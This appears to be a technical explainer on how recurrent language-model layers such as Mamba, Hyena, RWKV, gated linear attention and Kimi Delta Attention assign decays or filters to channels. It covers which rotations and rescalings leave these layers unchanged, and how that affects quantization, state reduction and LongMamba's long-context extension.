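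Most of the filters in StripedHyena 2 didn't need to be long. It combines three kinds of Hyena layer, with filters of about 7 weights, about 128 weights, or the full length of the input sequence. A model with full-length filters in every Hyena layer reached a perplexity of 2.87 on DNA. Replacing two-thirds of these layers with the shortest kind gave 2.88, and an equal mix of the three kinds gave 2.83. All of these models also had five attention layers.

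The full-length filters in StripedHyena 2 are sums of decaying exponentials, and no small network generates them. A Mamba channel would have the same kind of filter if its step size, $B$ and $C$ were constant across tokens.

### RWKV-4: one decay and two running sums

The fourth version of RWKV, which Peng and colleagues describe, reduces a channel's memory to two numbers. One is a running sum of values, $p$, and the other a running sum of weights, $z$. Both fade by the same factor at each token:

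$$p_t[c] = e^{-w[c]}p_{t-1}[c] + e^{k_t[c]}v_t[c], \qquad z_t[c] = e^{-w[c]}z_{t-1}[c] + e^{k_t[c]}.$$

The output is their ratio, with an adjustment for the current token:

$$\mathrm{wkv}_t[c] = \frac{p_{t-1}[c] + e^{u[c]+k_t[c]}\,v_t[c]}{z_{t-1}[c] + e^{u[c]+k_t[c]}}.$$

Training sets the decay $w[c]$ and the adjustment $u[c]$ for each channel, and neither changes with the text. The ratio is a weighted average, so it always lies between the smallest and largest values the channel has received, whereas a Mamba channel's output can fall outside the range of its inputs.

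The key $k_t[c]$ is a single number that sets the token's weight in this channel. A token with a key of 3 starts with about 20 times the weight of a token with a key of 0. If the channel keeps 90 percent of its contents at each step, the first token's weight falls to that of a new token with a key of 0 after about 28 steps. If the channel keeps half, this takes four or five steps.

The layer then multiplies each channel by a gate between 0 and 1, which it computes from a vector called the receptance. As in Hyena, the gate scales the channel's whole output and can't select an earlier token. This may partly explain why the early RWKV model did badly at associative recall.

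Each channel's memory is completely separate from the others, but large matrices compute its key, value and receptance from the whole residual vector. In the 14-billion-parameter model, each layer has about 341 million weights in matrices and only 56,320 in vectors with one entry per channel. Those vectors include 5,120 decays per layer, or 204,800 in the whole model.

RWKV-4 also treats residual-stream channels separately in one place. Before computing keys, values and receptances, it blends each channel of the normalized residual vector with the same channel at the previous token:

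$$\tilde{x}_t[c] = \mu[c]\,x_t[c] + (1-\mu[c])\,x_{t-1}[c].$$

Peng and colleagues call this the token shift. Its proportions $\mu[c]$ differ from channel to channel, and the layer has a separate set for keys, values and receptances. It does a similar job to Mamba's short convolution, but it acts before any matrix has mixed the channels.

### Later RWKV and gated linear attention move the decay to the key axis

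Versions 5 and 6 of RWKV, known as Eagle and Finch after the paper that introduced them, *Eagle and Finch* (2024), replaced the two running sums with a matrix for each head. In the notation used earlier for linear attention, with a row for each key channel and a column for each value channel, the update is

$$S_t = \operatorname{diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

Here $\operatorname{diag}(a_t)$ is the diagonal matrix of decay factors, so it multiplies row $j$ by $a_t[j]$. In version 5, the decay vector is the same at every token. In version 6, the model computes it from the current and previous tokens. A head typically has 64 key channels and 64 value channels, so each value channel now has 64 numbers of memory instead of two. The receptance now serves as the query, and the current token still gets a separate adjustment.

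Apart from that adjustment, version 6 has the same update as gated linear attention. With the matrix transposed, the update is $S_t = S_{t-1}\operatorname{diag}(a_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}$, the form that Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) use in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*.

If we expand the update back to the first token, output channel $c$ becomes

$$o_t[c] = \sum_{s\le t}\Big(\sum_j q_t[j]\,k_s[j]\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} a_r[j]\Big)\,v_s[c].$$

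The expression in brackets is the weight on token $s$. It depends on all the key channels $j$ but not on the output channel $c$. The table compares it with the weights in the other designs.

| Design | Weight that output channel $c$ gives to token $s$ | Does it differ between output channels? |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | A match over 16 state entries, each fading at a rate set by the entry and by $c$ | Yes |
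| Hyena | $q_t[c]\,h_{t-s}[c]\,k_s[c]$ | Yes |
| RWKV-4 | $e^{k_s[c]-(t-1-s)w[c]}$ for earlier tokens, divided by a total for channel $c$ | Yes |
| RWKV-6, gated linear attention | A match over key channels, each fading at its own rate | Not within a head |

In RWKV-4, as in Mamba-1, each channel that decays is also an output channel. If channel 12 decays slowly, the twelfth number in the output of the sequence-mixing step draws on distant tokens. In RWKV-6, the twelfth decay factor in a head belongs to key channel 12, but the twelfth output number comes from value channel 12. A head usually has 64 channels of each kind, so it is easy to pair them by mistake and sort the head's outputs by decay factors that don't correspond to them.

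A key channel's decay instead affects what the model stored at a particular address. Take a head with two key channels whose decay factors are 0.99 and 0.5. A token with key (1, 0) stores its value in the first row of the state, and 90 percent of it remains ten tokens later. A token with key (0, 1) stores its value in the second row, where only 0.1 percent remains after ten tokens. All the numbers in a row decay at the same rate. Most keys have components along both channels, so part of the stored value fades quickly and the rest fades slowly.

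This arrangement also suits the hardware. *LinQuant* (Tumma, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of the computation in which the accumulated decays multiply the queries and divide the keys. All the value channels in a head then share one matrix of token-to-token weights, so most of the computation is matrix multiplication, unlike in Mamba-1's scan.

Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, built HybridMamba, which combines Mamba-3's rotations with a separate decay for each state coordinate, as in Mamba-1. At about 500 million parameters and after 10 billion training tokens, the best version of HybridMamba performed slightly worse than Mamba-3, which has one decay per head. The models also differed in other ways, and Rochau trained each only once, but the result gives no sign that separate decays by themselves make a language model much better.

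### The delta rule connects the key channels

Gated linear attention adds each new value to whatever the memory already holds under that key. If a text says a meeting is on Monday and later says it has moved to Thursday, the two statements may produce similar keys, and the model will then read back a mixture of the two values. Decay reduces this problem only by weakening other stored information as well.

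The delta rule corrects the memory at one address. The model first reads what the memory returns for the current key, and then writes the difference between that and the new value. DeltaNet uses this rule without decay, and Gated DeltaNet adds one decay factor per head. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a decay factor for every key channel:

$$S_t = \big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big)\operatorname{diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

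The key has length 1, and $\beta_t$ is a single number that sets how strong the correction is. We can also write the update in two steps, much as *LeapQuant* (2026) does. The decayed memory is $\bar S = \operatorname{diag}(a_t)S_{t-1}$, and the new memory is

$$S_t = \bar S + \beta_t k_t\big(v_t - \bar S^{\top}k_t\big)^{\top}.$$

For example, in a head with two key channels, one value channel's column of the memory might hold 1 and 2. Decay factors of 0.9 and 0.5 reduce these to 0.9 and 1. The new token has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Reading the decayed column with this key gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34.

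| | Amount written along the key | New column | Value read back with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 2 | 2.1, 2.6 | 3.34 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 2 − 1.34 = 0.66 | 1.296, 1.528 | 2 |

Gated linear attention returns the new value plus what remained of the old contents. Kimi Delta Attention returns exactly the new value.

The delta rule's correction makes it harder to study key channels one at a time, because the contents of one channel affect another whenever the current key has components along both. Suppose the second entry of the column had been 4 instead of 2. It would have faded to 2, the reading would have been 2.14, and the model would have written −0.14 along the key instead of 0.66. The first entry would then have ended at 0.816 instead of 1.296, even though its previous contents, its decay, the key and the value were the same. In gated linear attention,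 nothing stored in one key channel can affect another key channel in the same memory.

A change of axes can't generally undo this. Rochau shows that a single set of axes can separate a recurrence into independent memories only if each token's update matrix can be separated this way on its own and the matrices commute, meaning they can be multiplied in any order. The decay matrices in gated linear attention meet both conditions, but two delta-rule corrections don't commute when their keys are neither parallel nor perpendicular. Rochau therefore places Mamba-1 to Mamba-3 and gated linear attention among the models that one set of axes can separate, and excludes DeltaNet and RWKV-7 except in special cases. Kimi Delta Attention reduces to DeltaNet when nothing decays, so it has the same obstacle.

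RWKV-7, released in 2025, generalizes the delta rule further. In the same notation, its update is

$$S_t = \big(\operatorname{diag}(a_t) - (\eta_t\odot\kappa_t)\,\kappa_t^{\top}\big)S_{t-1} + \tilde{k}_t v_t^{\top},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model reads the old contents with one key, $\kappa_t$, and writes the new value with another, $\tilde{k}_t$, so it can erase at one address and store at a different one. The strength of the correction, $\eta_t$, is a vector with an entry for each key channel, where Kimi Delta Attention has the single number $\beta_t$. A key channel in RWKV-7 therefore has its own decay and its own rate of correction, but its contents still depend on the other key channels.

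The value channels remain separate in all these updates, because each column of the memory changes according to its own previous contents and its own entry of $v_t$, never according to another column. Tumma and colleagues describe the recurrence as acting independently along the value axis. But all the columns in a head follow the same rule, with the same decays, keys and corrections, so the recurrence gives no value channel its own dynamics. In models with the delta rule, then, the channels with individual decays are not the ones with separate memories, whereas each inner channel in Mamba-1 and each channel in RWKV-4 has both.

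### Which models use which design

Some large models from 2025 and 2026 use scalar decay and others use diagonal decay, usually alongside some attention layers. Tumma and colleagues worked with three of them: Nemotron-H, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2 layers, Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Linear, which uses Kimi Delta Attention. The first two have one decay per head, and the third has one per key channel. *LeapQuant* also includes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses Kimi Delta Attention.

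The largest model with a separate decay for each key channel is probably Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Kimi's announcement, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and is built on Kimi Delta Attention. It has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every layer of a compressed form of attention, according to the release text in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Filter sharing is also used at scale in Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters that is built on StripedHyena 2.

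| Design | What has its own decay or filter | What the channels share | Models from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | Each inner channel, with 16 rates inside it | $B$ and $C$ | – |
| Mamba-2 | Each head | Decay within a head; $B$ and $C$ | Nemotron-H |
| Hyena | Each output channel | The network that generates the filters | – |
| MultiHyena | Each head | Filter and query–key match within a head | – |
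| StripedHyena 2 | Each group of channels | Filter within a group; gates stay separate | Evo 2 |
| RWKV-4 | Each output channel | No part of the memory | – |
| RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 | Each key channel | All value channels in a head use the same weights | – |
| RWKV-7 | Each key channel, which also has its own correction rate | As in RWKV-6; the correction also links key channels | RWKV-7 |
| Gated linear attention | Each key channel | All value channels in a head use the same weights | – |
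| Gated DeltaNet | Each head | Decay and correction strength within a head | Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Each key channel | Correction strength within a head; the correction also links key channels | Kimi Linear, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash |

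## Which changes of basis would leave these layers unchanged?

In the algebraic test, giving each channel its own decay or filter limits which rotations the neighbouring matrices can undo. In linear attention, the limits differ between the key and value axes of the memory. Fewer rotations preserve the whole layer than preserve its recurrence alone.

### Channels with different decays can't mix

Take one head of gated linear attention, with the update $S_t = \operatorname{diag}(a_t)S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$ and the output $o_t = S_t^{\top}q_t$. Suppose we rotate every key and every query by the same matrix $R$. The match between a query and a key stays the same, because rotations preserve dot products. For the output to stay the same too, the memory has to become $RS_t$, which is the old memory written in the new coordinates. Its contents would then have to fade as follows:

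$$R\operatorname{diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} = \big(R\operatorname{diag}(a_t)R^{\top}\big)\,RS_{t-1}.$$

But the layer has only a list of decay factors, so it multiplies $RS_{t-1}$ by $\operatorname{diag}(a_t)$ instead. The two results agree for every possible memory only if $R$ and $\operatorname{diag}(a_t)$ commute, so that $R\operatorname{diag}(a_t) = \operatorname{diag}(a_t)R$.

We can check this condition entry by entry. For any matrix $M$, entry $(i,j)$ of $M\operatorname{diag}(a)$ is $M_{ij}a_j$, and the same entry of $\operatorname{diag}(a)M$ is $a_iM_{ij}$. The matrices therefore commute only if

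$$(a_i - a_j)\,M_{ij} = 0 \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

If channels $i$ and $j$ have different decays, $M_{ij}$ must be zero, so $M$ can't mix them. If their decays are equal, $M_{ij}$ can be anything.

For example, a head might have two key channels with decays 0.9 and 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, the matrix that the memory needs is

$$R\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}R^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.2\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

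At each token, each new channel would have to keep 70 percent of its own contents and add 20 percent of the other's. (Rotating the other way changes 0.2 to −0.2.) Two separate decay factors can't do this. If the layer kept using 0.9 and 0.5 in the rotated coordinates, a column of memory holding (1, 0) in the original coordinates would become (0.7, −0.2) after one token, when it should be (0.9, 0). But if both decays were 0.9, the matrix would be 0.9 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere in any rotated basis.

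Leakage depends on how far apart the decays are. With a 45-degree rotation, the off-diagonal entry is half the difference between the decays. For decays of 0.90 and 0.89 it is 0.005, and after ten tokens the accumulated leakage is still only about 0.018. So although the algebraic test gives a yes-or-no answer, a trained model could have channels that we can mix with almost no effect.

In models whose decays depend on the text, a change of basis can mix two channels without changing the layer only if their decays are equal at every token. RWKV-6 and gated linear attention compute each channel's decay with separate weights, so two channels would match at every token only by coincidence.

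Mamba-3 has one decay per head, but it also rotates each pair of state entries by an angle that depends on the token. Rotations within the same plane commute, so we can turn the axes of any pair by a fixed angle without changing the layer, but we can't mix two pairs that rotate by different angles.

### What makes the channel axes special

The argument above assumes that the layer keeps its list of decay factors. Rochau proves that any fixed, invertible change of the memory's axes preserves the output if we also transform the update matrix. In the example, the list (0.9, 0.5) would become a full matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it. The result is still a valid recurrence, but it is no longer gated linear attention.

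The memory along each channel axis therefore decays without mixing into the other channels. When all the decays differ, only the channel axes have this property, though they can be reordered, reversed or rescaled. This is a stronger result than we get for a transformer's residual stream, where the algebra doesn't single out any axes.

If the axes may change from one token to the next, the decay can be removed from the memory. Suppose a channel halves its contents at every token. We would get the same output if we left the contents alone, doubled the weight of the write at each new token, and halved the weight of the read each time. Rochau shows that this works for any recurrence whose update matrices are invertible, but the writes and reads then depend on the entire text so far.

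*LinQuant* uses a similar rearrangement over short stretches of text. Tumma and colleagues multiply the queries by the accumulated decays and divide the keys by them. They can then rotate both freely when computing the token-to-token weights within a stretch, but they can't freely rotate the memory that passes from one stretch to the next.

### Hyena needs the filters to match at every distance

A Hyena channel has a weight for each distance, or lag, so its convolution contains a separate diagonal matrix for each lag:

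$$(h*u)_t = \sum_j \operatorname{diag}(h_j)\,u_{t-j}.$$

The vector $h_j$ contains each channel's filter weight at lag $j$. A matrix $M$ commutes with the convolution only if it commutes with the diagonal matrix $\mathrm{diag}(h_j)$ for every $j$. $M$ can therefore mix two channels only if their filters agree at every lag.

Suppose one channel's filter is 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and another's is 1, 0.2 and 0.25. Rotating the two channels by 45 degrees changes nothing at lags 0 and 2, where the filters agree. At lag 1, the rotated filter has off-diagonal entries of 0.15, so a difference at a single lag is enough to stop the rotation from leaving the layer unchanged.

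MultiHyena gives all the channels in a head the same filter, so the filter no longer prevents mixing within a head. StripedHyena 2 also shares filters, but its gates still multiply each channel separately and prevent the rotation that the shared filter would allow.

### The two axes of a linear-attention memory

Rotations that preserve a layer's output are useful for quantization, which stores numbers with only a few bits. Numbers that share a scale must use the same rounding step, so one very large channel forces a coarse step on the rest. A rotation before rounding can spread the large values over many channels. Tumma and colleagues worked out when such changes of basis preserve the output exactly for six recurrences.

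| Recurrence | Decay | Rotate keys and queries together | Scale keys one way and queries the other | Rotate or rescale values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mamba-2 | One per head | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gated linear attention | One per key channel | Only between channels with equal decays | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaNet | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | Yes | No | Yes |
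| Kimi Delta Attention | One per key channel | Only between channels with equal decays | No | Yes |

The key-rotation column follows from the commutation rule. A single decay per head is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it commutes with every rotation. Separate decays for each channel commute with a rotation only if it doesn't mix channels whose decays differ.

Values behave differently because they lie along the other axis of the memory. If we rotate every value by $R_V$, the update becomes

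$$S_tR_V^{\top} = \operatorname{diag}(a_t)\big(S_{t-1}R_V^{\top}\big) + k_t\,(R_Vv_t)^{\top}.$$

The decay and the delta rule's correction both multiply the memory from the left, while the rotation multiplies it from the right, so the rotation can be applied before or after them with the same result. The output is rotated too, and the layer has to undo the rotation before any later step that treats the channels separately. The same reasoning applies to ordinary attention, where all the value channels of a head share one weight per token.

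Mamba-1, which is not one of the six, allows fewer changes of basis. Its decay depends on both the inner channel and the state entry, so rotating either axis would generally change the layer. The inner channels correspond to values, but mixing them would combine states that decay at different rates.

### The delta rule forbids rescaling but allows rotation

Rescaling works in gated linear attention because diagonal matrices commute. We can double a key channel and halve the matching query channel without changing the output, so a key channel's size relative to its neighbours has no meaning by itself. Tumma and colleagues use this freedom to even out the sizes of keys and queries before rounding.

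The delta rule also reads the memory with the key, so adjusting the query can't compensate for rescaling a key channel. In the earlier example for Kimi Delta Attention, the decayed column was (0.9, 1) and the key was (0.6, 0.8), so the model read back 1.34. Doubling the first key channel changes the key to (1.2, 0.8) and the column to (1.8, 1), so the model reads back 2.96 and makes the wrong correction. A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves the dot product between the key and the column.

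In Kimi Delta Attention, separate decays rule out rotations between channels with different decay rates, and the delta rule prevents rescaling. We can still reorder the channels, or flip the signs of a key channel, its query channel and its row of memory together, without changing the layer's output.

*LinQuant* also covers three changes that move a factor from one place in the calculation to another without changing the axes. For example, halving a token's value has the same effect on what the token writes as halving its key, so a decay shared by a whole head can move from the keys to the values. When each key channel has its own decay, only a factor common to all the channels can move. The differences between channels have to stay with the keys because the value axis has nothing that corresponds to them.

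These rules predict where rotations help in practice. Tumma and colleagues trained models that differed mainly in their recurrence, then stored the inputs to the recurrence's matrix multiplications in 6 bits. Rotating keys and queries reduced the error in models with no decay or one decay per head. It helped little in models with a decay for each key channel, where the memory itself had to stay unrotated. Rescaling keys reduced the error where the recurrence allowed it, including in gated linear attention.

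The value-side changes also worked in Kimi Linear, a large model with separate decays. Its perplexity was 5.519 at full precision and 5.551 with plain 8-bit storage of the numbers in its recurrence. Rescaling and then rotating the values lowered the 8-bit figure to 5.530.

### Short convolutions single out the axes again

Even if a recurrence is unchanged by any rotation, the full layer may not be. In DeltaNet and its relatives, queries, keys and values usually pass through a short convolution and the SiLU function before the recurrence. Mamba-2 applies the same two steps to $B$, $C$ and its inner channels.

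Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, encountered this problem when they tried to shrink the memory of trained models. A natural method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the keys vary most. One would rotate the keys and queries onto these directions and discard the least important. To make the model faster, the rotation has to be part of the matrices that compute the keys and queries, but those matrices come before the convolutions.

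The convolution has a separate filter for each channel, so the argument for Hyena applies, with fewer lags. If two channels have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at some lag, a 45-degree rotation turns them into a matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.3 off it. Nazari and Rusch prove that the separate filters closest to the rotated convolution are weighted averages of the old ones. In this case, both channels would get a weight of 0.5, and the 0.3 terms that mix them would be lost.

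They tested this approximation on a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters and a perplexity of 29.8. Keeping only the half of the directions that PCA ranked highest raised the perplexity to about 320,000. Keeping only the lowest-ranked half raised it to about 240,000, so the ranking was no longer useful for choosing which directions to keep.

They then trained a version in which all the channels in a head shared one filter. Keeping the highest-ranked half gave a perplexity of 156, against about 61,000 for the lowest-ranked half. Sharing the filter removed most of the damage, which is good evidence that the convolution had caused it. But 156 is still poor. This model started at 29.6, and dropping half of its original channels, chosen with gradients, raised that only to 33.7. SiLU probably accounts for part of the difference, because it still acts on each channel separately.

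Separate filters seem to matter little for language. Sharing them within each head lowered average accuracy on a set of standard tasks from 44.2 to 43.8 percent. Nazari and Rusch also found that the filters within some heads of the ordinary model were already similar, but not similar enough for averaging them to work.

### SiLU, gates and normalization

SiLU is stricter than a decay or a filter because it rules out rescaling as well as rotation. Doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from about 0.73 to about 1.76. Flipping the sign of the input doesn't just flip the sign of the output either, since SiLU(−1) is about −0.27 rather than −0.73. The only change of basis after SiLU that the matrix before it can reproduce is a reordering of the channels.

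An elementwise gate multiplies the vector by a diagonal matrix whose entries change with the token. For example, the gate (1, 0) turns the vector (3, 5) into (3, 0). If we rotate the gate and the vector by 45 degrees, multiply them channel by channel and rotate back, we get about (2.12, 3.54) instead. Different gate values can't fix this in general, because the original operation has off-diagonal entries in the rotated basis and a gate has none. Rescaling a channel can leave the output unchanged if no function such as SiLU is applied between the scaling and the factor that cancels it. In Hyena, we can double $v$ and halve the final gate in the same channel without changing the output.

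Normalization allows more changes of basis. Dividing a key by its length gives the same result in any rotated basis, though not in a rescaled one. RMSNorm, a common type of normalization, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each channel by a learned constant. Rotating the basis doesn't affect the division, but it does affect the multiplication, unless a matrix follows immediately and can absorb the constants.

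Tumma and colleagues therefore rotate the keys, queries and values at runtime, after the convolution and SiLU. They undo the value rotation before it can interfere with the output gate or normalization. These are extra operations, because no change to the model's existing weights would have the same effect.

### What remains free in each design

The table lists the recurrence or filter alone separately from the whole layer, where only the weights may change. Its entries for linear attention assume that queries, keys and values pass through short convolutions and SiLU.

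| Design and axis | Free in the recurrence or filter | Free in the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, inner channels | Reordering and rescaling | Reordering |
| Mamba-1, state entries | Reordering, and scaling $B$ one way and $C$ the other | The same |
| Mamba-2, inner channels | Any mixing within a head | Reordering within a head |
| Mamba-2, state entries | Any mixing, if $B$ and $C$ change together | Reordering |
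| Hyena, channels | Reordering and rescaling | Reordering, and rescaling that the gates cancel |
| RWKV-4, channels | Reordering, and rescaling the values | The same |
| Gated linear attention, key channels | Reordering, and scaling keys one way and queries the other | Reordering |
| Gated DeltaNet, key channels | Any rotation of keys and queries together | Reordering |
| Kimi Delta Attention, key channels | Reordering and reversing signs | Reordering |
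| All three linear-attention designs, value channels | Any mixing within a head | Reordering within a head |

Channels can always be reordered without changing what the layer computes, as long as every decay, filter and matrix entry moves with its channel. A channel's number is therefore arbitrary, and channel 12 in one trained model has no particular relation to channel 12 in another.

Mamba's inner channels pass the algebraic test with or without separate decays. Mamba-2 uses one decay per head, but its convolution, SiLU and gate still fix the same axes, for the same reason that an activation function fixes the neurons of a transformer's MLP. Separate decays also let the dynamics differ from channel to channel, whereas all channels in a Mamba-2 head share the same memory length.

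### The residual stream is a separate question

None of this applies automatically to the residual stream because, as in a transformer, the matrices that read from the stream and write to it can absorb a rotation. Every inner channel then receives the same numbers as before, so its scan, convolution and gate are unaffected. RMSNorm doesn't prevent this, because the matrix that follows it can absorb its learned scales.

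Nazari and colleagues used this freedom in eleven models with 1.3 billion parameters each. Two had ordinary attention, and the others had recurrences with no decay, one decay per head or one per key channel. The researchers quantized weights and activations to 4 bits and measured the loss of quality with and without rotating the residual stream. Rotation reduced the loss in all eleven models. It cut the increase in perplexity caused by quantization from 98 to 37 percent in an attention model, and from 48 to 37 percent in a model with separate decays and the delta rule.

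RWKV-4 is an exception because its token shift comes before any matrix has mixed the residual channels. The shift's proportions form a diagonal matrix $\operatorname{diag}(\mu)$. A rotation of the residual channels must commute with $\operatorname{diag}(\mu)$ to leave the layer unchanged, so it can't mix channels with different proportions. The residual axes therefore pass the algebraic test in RWKV-4, but not in Mamba or Hyena.

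### Exact rotations can make a quantized memory worse

A rotation that has no effect at full precision can change the result once the model rounds its numbers. When a recurrent model generates text with a quantized memory, it rounds the memory again after every token, so rounding errors from one token can affect how the model rounds at the next.

Nazari and colleagues tested this by giving each value channel its own scale, shared by all its entries along the key axis. They then rotated the memory along the key axis before rounding. For a single rounding to 4 bits, the rotation reduced the typical error, as intended, from roughly a quarter or more of the memory's size to about 15 percent.

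Over many tokens, the result was often the reverse. The table gives the median increase in prediction error (cross-entropy) per token for four models with 4-bit memories. For the last two columns, the researchers took the scales from a second copy of the memory that they never rounded.

| Recurrence | Unrotated | Rotated | Unrotated, scales from exact copy | Rotated, scales from exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
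| Mamba-2 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gated linear attention | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.39 | 1.37 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The last two columns suggest a feedback loop. The model normally sets each scale from the largest number in the stored memory, which already contains earlier rounding errors. Those errors can enlarge the scale, which makes the rounding coarser and the errors larger at the next token. Rotation strengthened this loop. Taking the scales from an exact copy broke the loop and removed most of the harm from rotation.

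Some harm remained in Gated DeltaNet and in Qwen3.5, a large model that uses it. Nazari and colleagues attribute the harm in Qwen3.5 to the direction of the rounding errors. Without rotation, much of the error falls along key directions that the queries hardly use, so it has little effect on the output. Rotation spreads the error into directions that the queries use. The recurrence in Qwen3.5 would allow any rotation of its keys and queries, but its key channels are evidently not interchangeable in practice.

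At 8 bits, however, rotating the key axis made little difference or helped in most models. In Nemotron-H it helped even at 4 bits, where the increase in error fell from 0.52 to 0.19. At 8, 6 and 4 bits, rotating the value axis, with one scale per key channel, reduced the error in all eight models tested. But using one scale per key channel failed badly in Nemotron-H even with the rotation. Nazari and colleagues' final method uses one scale per value channel and leaves the memory unrotated.

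## Does Mamba have local and global channels?

Because Mamba's channels have separate decays, they can retain information for different lengths of time, and in trained models the differences are large. The published measurements fit a continuous range of memory lengths better than two separate groups. *LongMamba* sorts the channels into local ones, which draw only on nearby tokens, and global ones, which draw on the whole training context. The differences in memory length help in extending a model to longer texts.

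### Half-life as a measure of memory length

At each token, a state entry keeps the fraction $e^{\Delta A}$ of its contents. With a constant step size, it loses half of them after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\Delta\,|A|}$$

tokens. When $A=-1$, a step size of 0.001 gives a half-life of about 693 tokens, and a step size of 0.1 gives about 7.

Mamba's step size changes from token to token, so the formula needs an average step size, which can give a misleading half-life. Suppose a channel with $A=-1$ has a step size of 3 at the first token of each 25-token sentence and 0.001 at the other tokens. It keeps about 98 percent of its contents until the sentence ends, then erases 95 percent of them at the start of the next. Its average step size is about 0.12, which gives a half-life of 6 tokens, even though the channel keeps nearly everything within a sentence.

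Real models show some of this behaviour. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) compared Mamba's step sizes with the time people spend reading each word. In many layers of a 130-million-parameter model, the average step size rose at the start of a sentence.

Half-life also describes only what the memory holds, while the vector $C$ determines whether the output uses it. The attention weights that Ali and colleagues derived for each channel reflect both, so they better show how far back a channel reaches on a particular text.

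### Channels differ before training starts

The Mamba code in lrnnx, an open-source library of recurrent models, draws each channel's initial step size at random on a logarithmic scale. With Gu and Dao's limits of 0.001 and 0.1, about half the channels start below 0.01. Every channel starts with the same 16 values of $A$, so at initialization only the step size makes one channel slower than another.

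| Starting step size | Half-life of entry 1 ($A=-1$) | Entry 4 ($A=-4$) | Entry 16 ($A=-16$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 tokens | 173 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

An untrained model therefore already has a hundredfold spread between channels and a sixteenfold spread within each channel, so the channels' ranges overlap. For example, the fastest entry of a channel with a step size of 0.001 fades sooner than the slowest entry of a channel with a step size of 0.01.

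Code for a Mamba-2-style model on Hugging Face uses the same range of step sizes and initializes the magnitude of each head's single $A$ between 1 and 16. At initialization, the slowest possible head has a half-life of 693 tokens, and the fastest loses more than half its contents at every token.

Comparing each channel's half-life before and after training would show how much of the final spread comes from training. Yamamoto and colleagues provide part of this comparison with a histogram of $e^A$ in the trained 130-million-parameter model. Most values are near zero, but most are also near zero before training, when 13 of the 16 values in each channel are below 0.02. Layers 16 and 17 have an unusually large share of values near 0.5. No value starts above 0.37, so training must have slowed the decay of these entries. Moving $e^A$ from 0.37 to 0.5 lengthens the half-life by only about 44 percent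 at the same step size. Larger changes in memory length would have to come from the step sizes, which the histogram doesn't include.

### LongMamba slows the forgetting in global channels

*LongMamba* first mapped attention in five channels in layer 12 of the same model, which was trained on texts of 2,000 tokens. It defined a channel's receptive field as the region where its attention weights exceed 0.001. This region was much shorter than the text in three channels and covered all 2,000 tokens in the other two. Maps of 48 randomly chosen channels showed both patterns.

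On a text of 16,000 tokens, the global channels no longer reached back to the beginning. Decay compounds, so a channel that keeps 5 percent of its contents over 2,000 tokens keeps about 4 parts in 100 billion over 16,000.

The method corrects this without retraining the model:

1. For each channel, it multiplies together the decay factors over the training length and averages the result over the state entries. If the average exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the channel counts as global.
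2. In global channels, it skips every token whose step size is below a cutoff. The channel's memory then stays exactly as it was, with no decay and no new input. Local channels process every token as usual.

Each global channel has its own cutoff for each text length, chosen to make the total decay over a long text match the total over the training length. The estimate of how often each step size occurs comes from five sample texts. If every token had the same step size, a channel would have to skip seven tokens in eight for a text eight times the training length. In practice it has to skip more, because the tokens it skips are the ones that cause the least decay.

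The table gives average scores on LongBench-E, a set of 13 tasks with long inputs, such as summarizing reports and completing code. Zamba2 combines Mamba-2 layers with attention.

| Model | Unmodified | DeciMamba | LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 8.37 | 13.38 | 17.33 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 8.21 | – | 17.34 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 11.43 | – | 17.82 |

The gains were uneven. Mamba-1.4B's accuracy rose from 16.4 to 46.3 percent on one code-completion task but fell from 3.9 to 2.9 percent on questions about scientific papers. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval tasks, Zamba2's average rose from 7.0 to 31.6 percent at 16,000 tokens and from 2.7 to 13.8 percent at 32,000.

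*DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier method that also drops tokens with small step sizes. In the layers that reach back furthest, it averages each token's step size over all the channels in the layer and keeps only the tokens with the largest averages, so every channel in the layer loses the same tokens.

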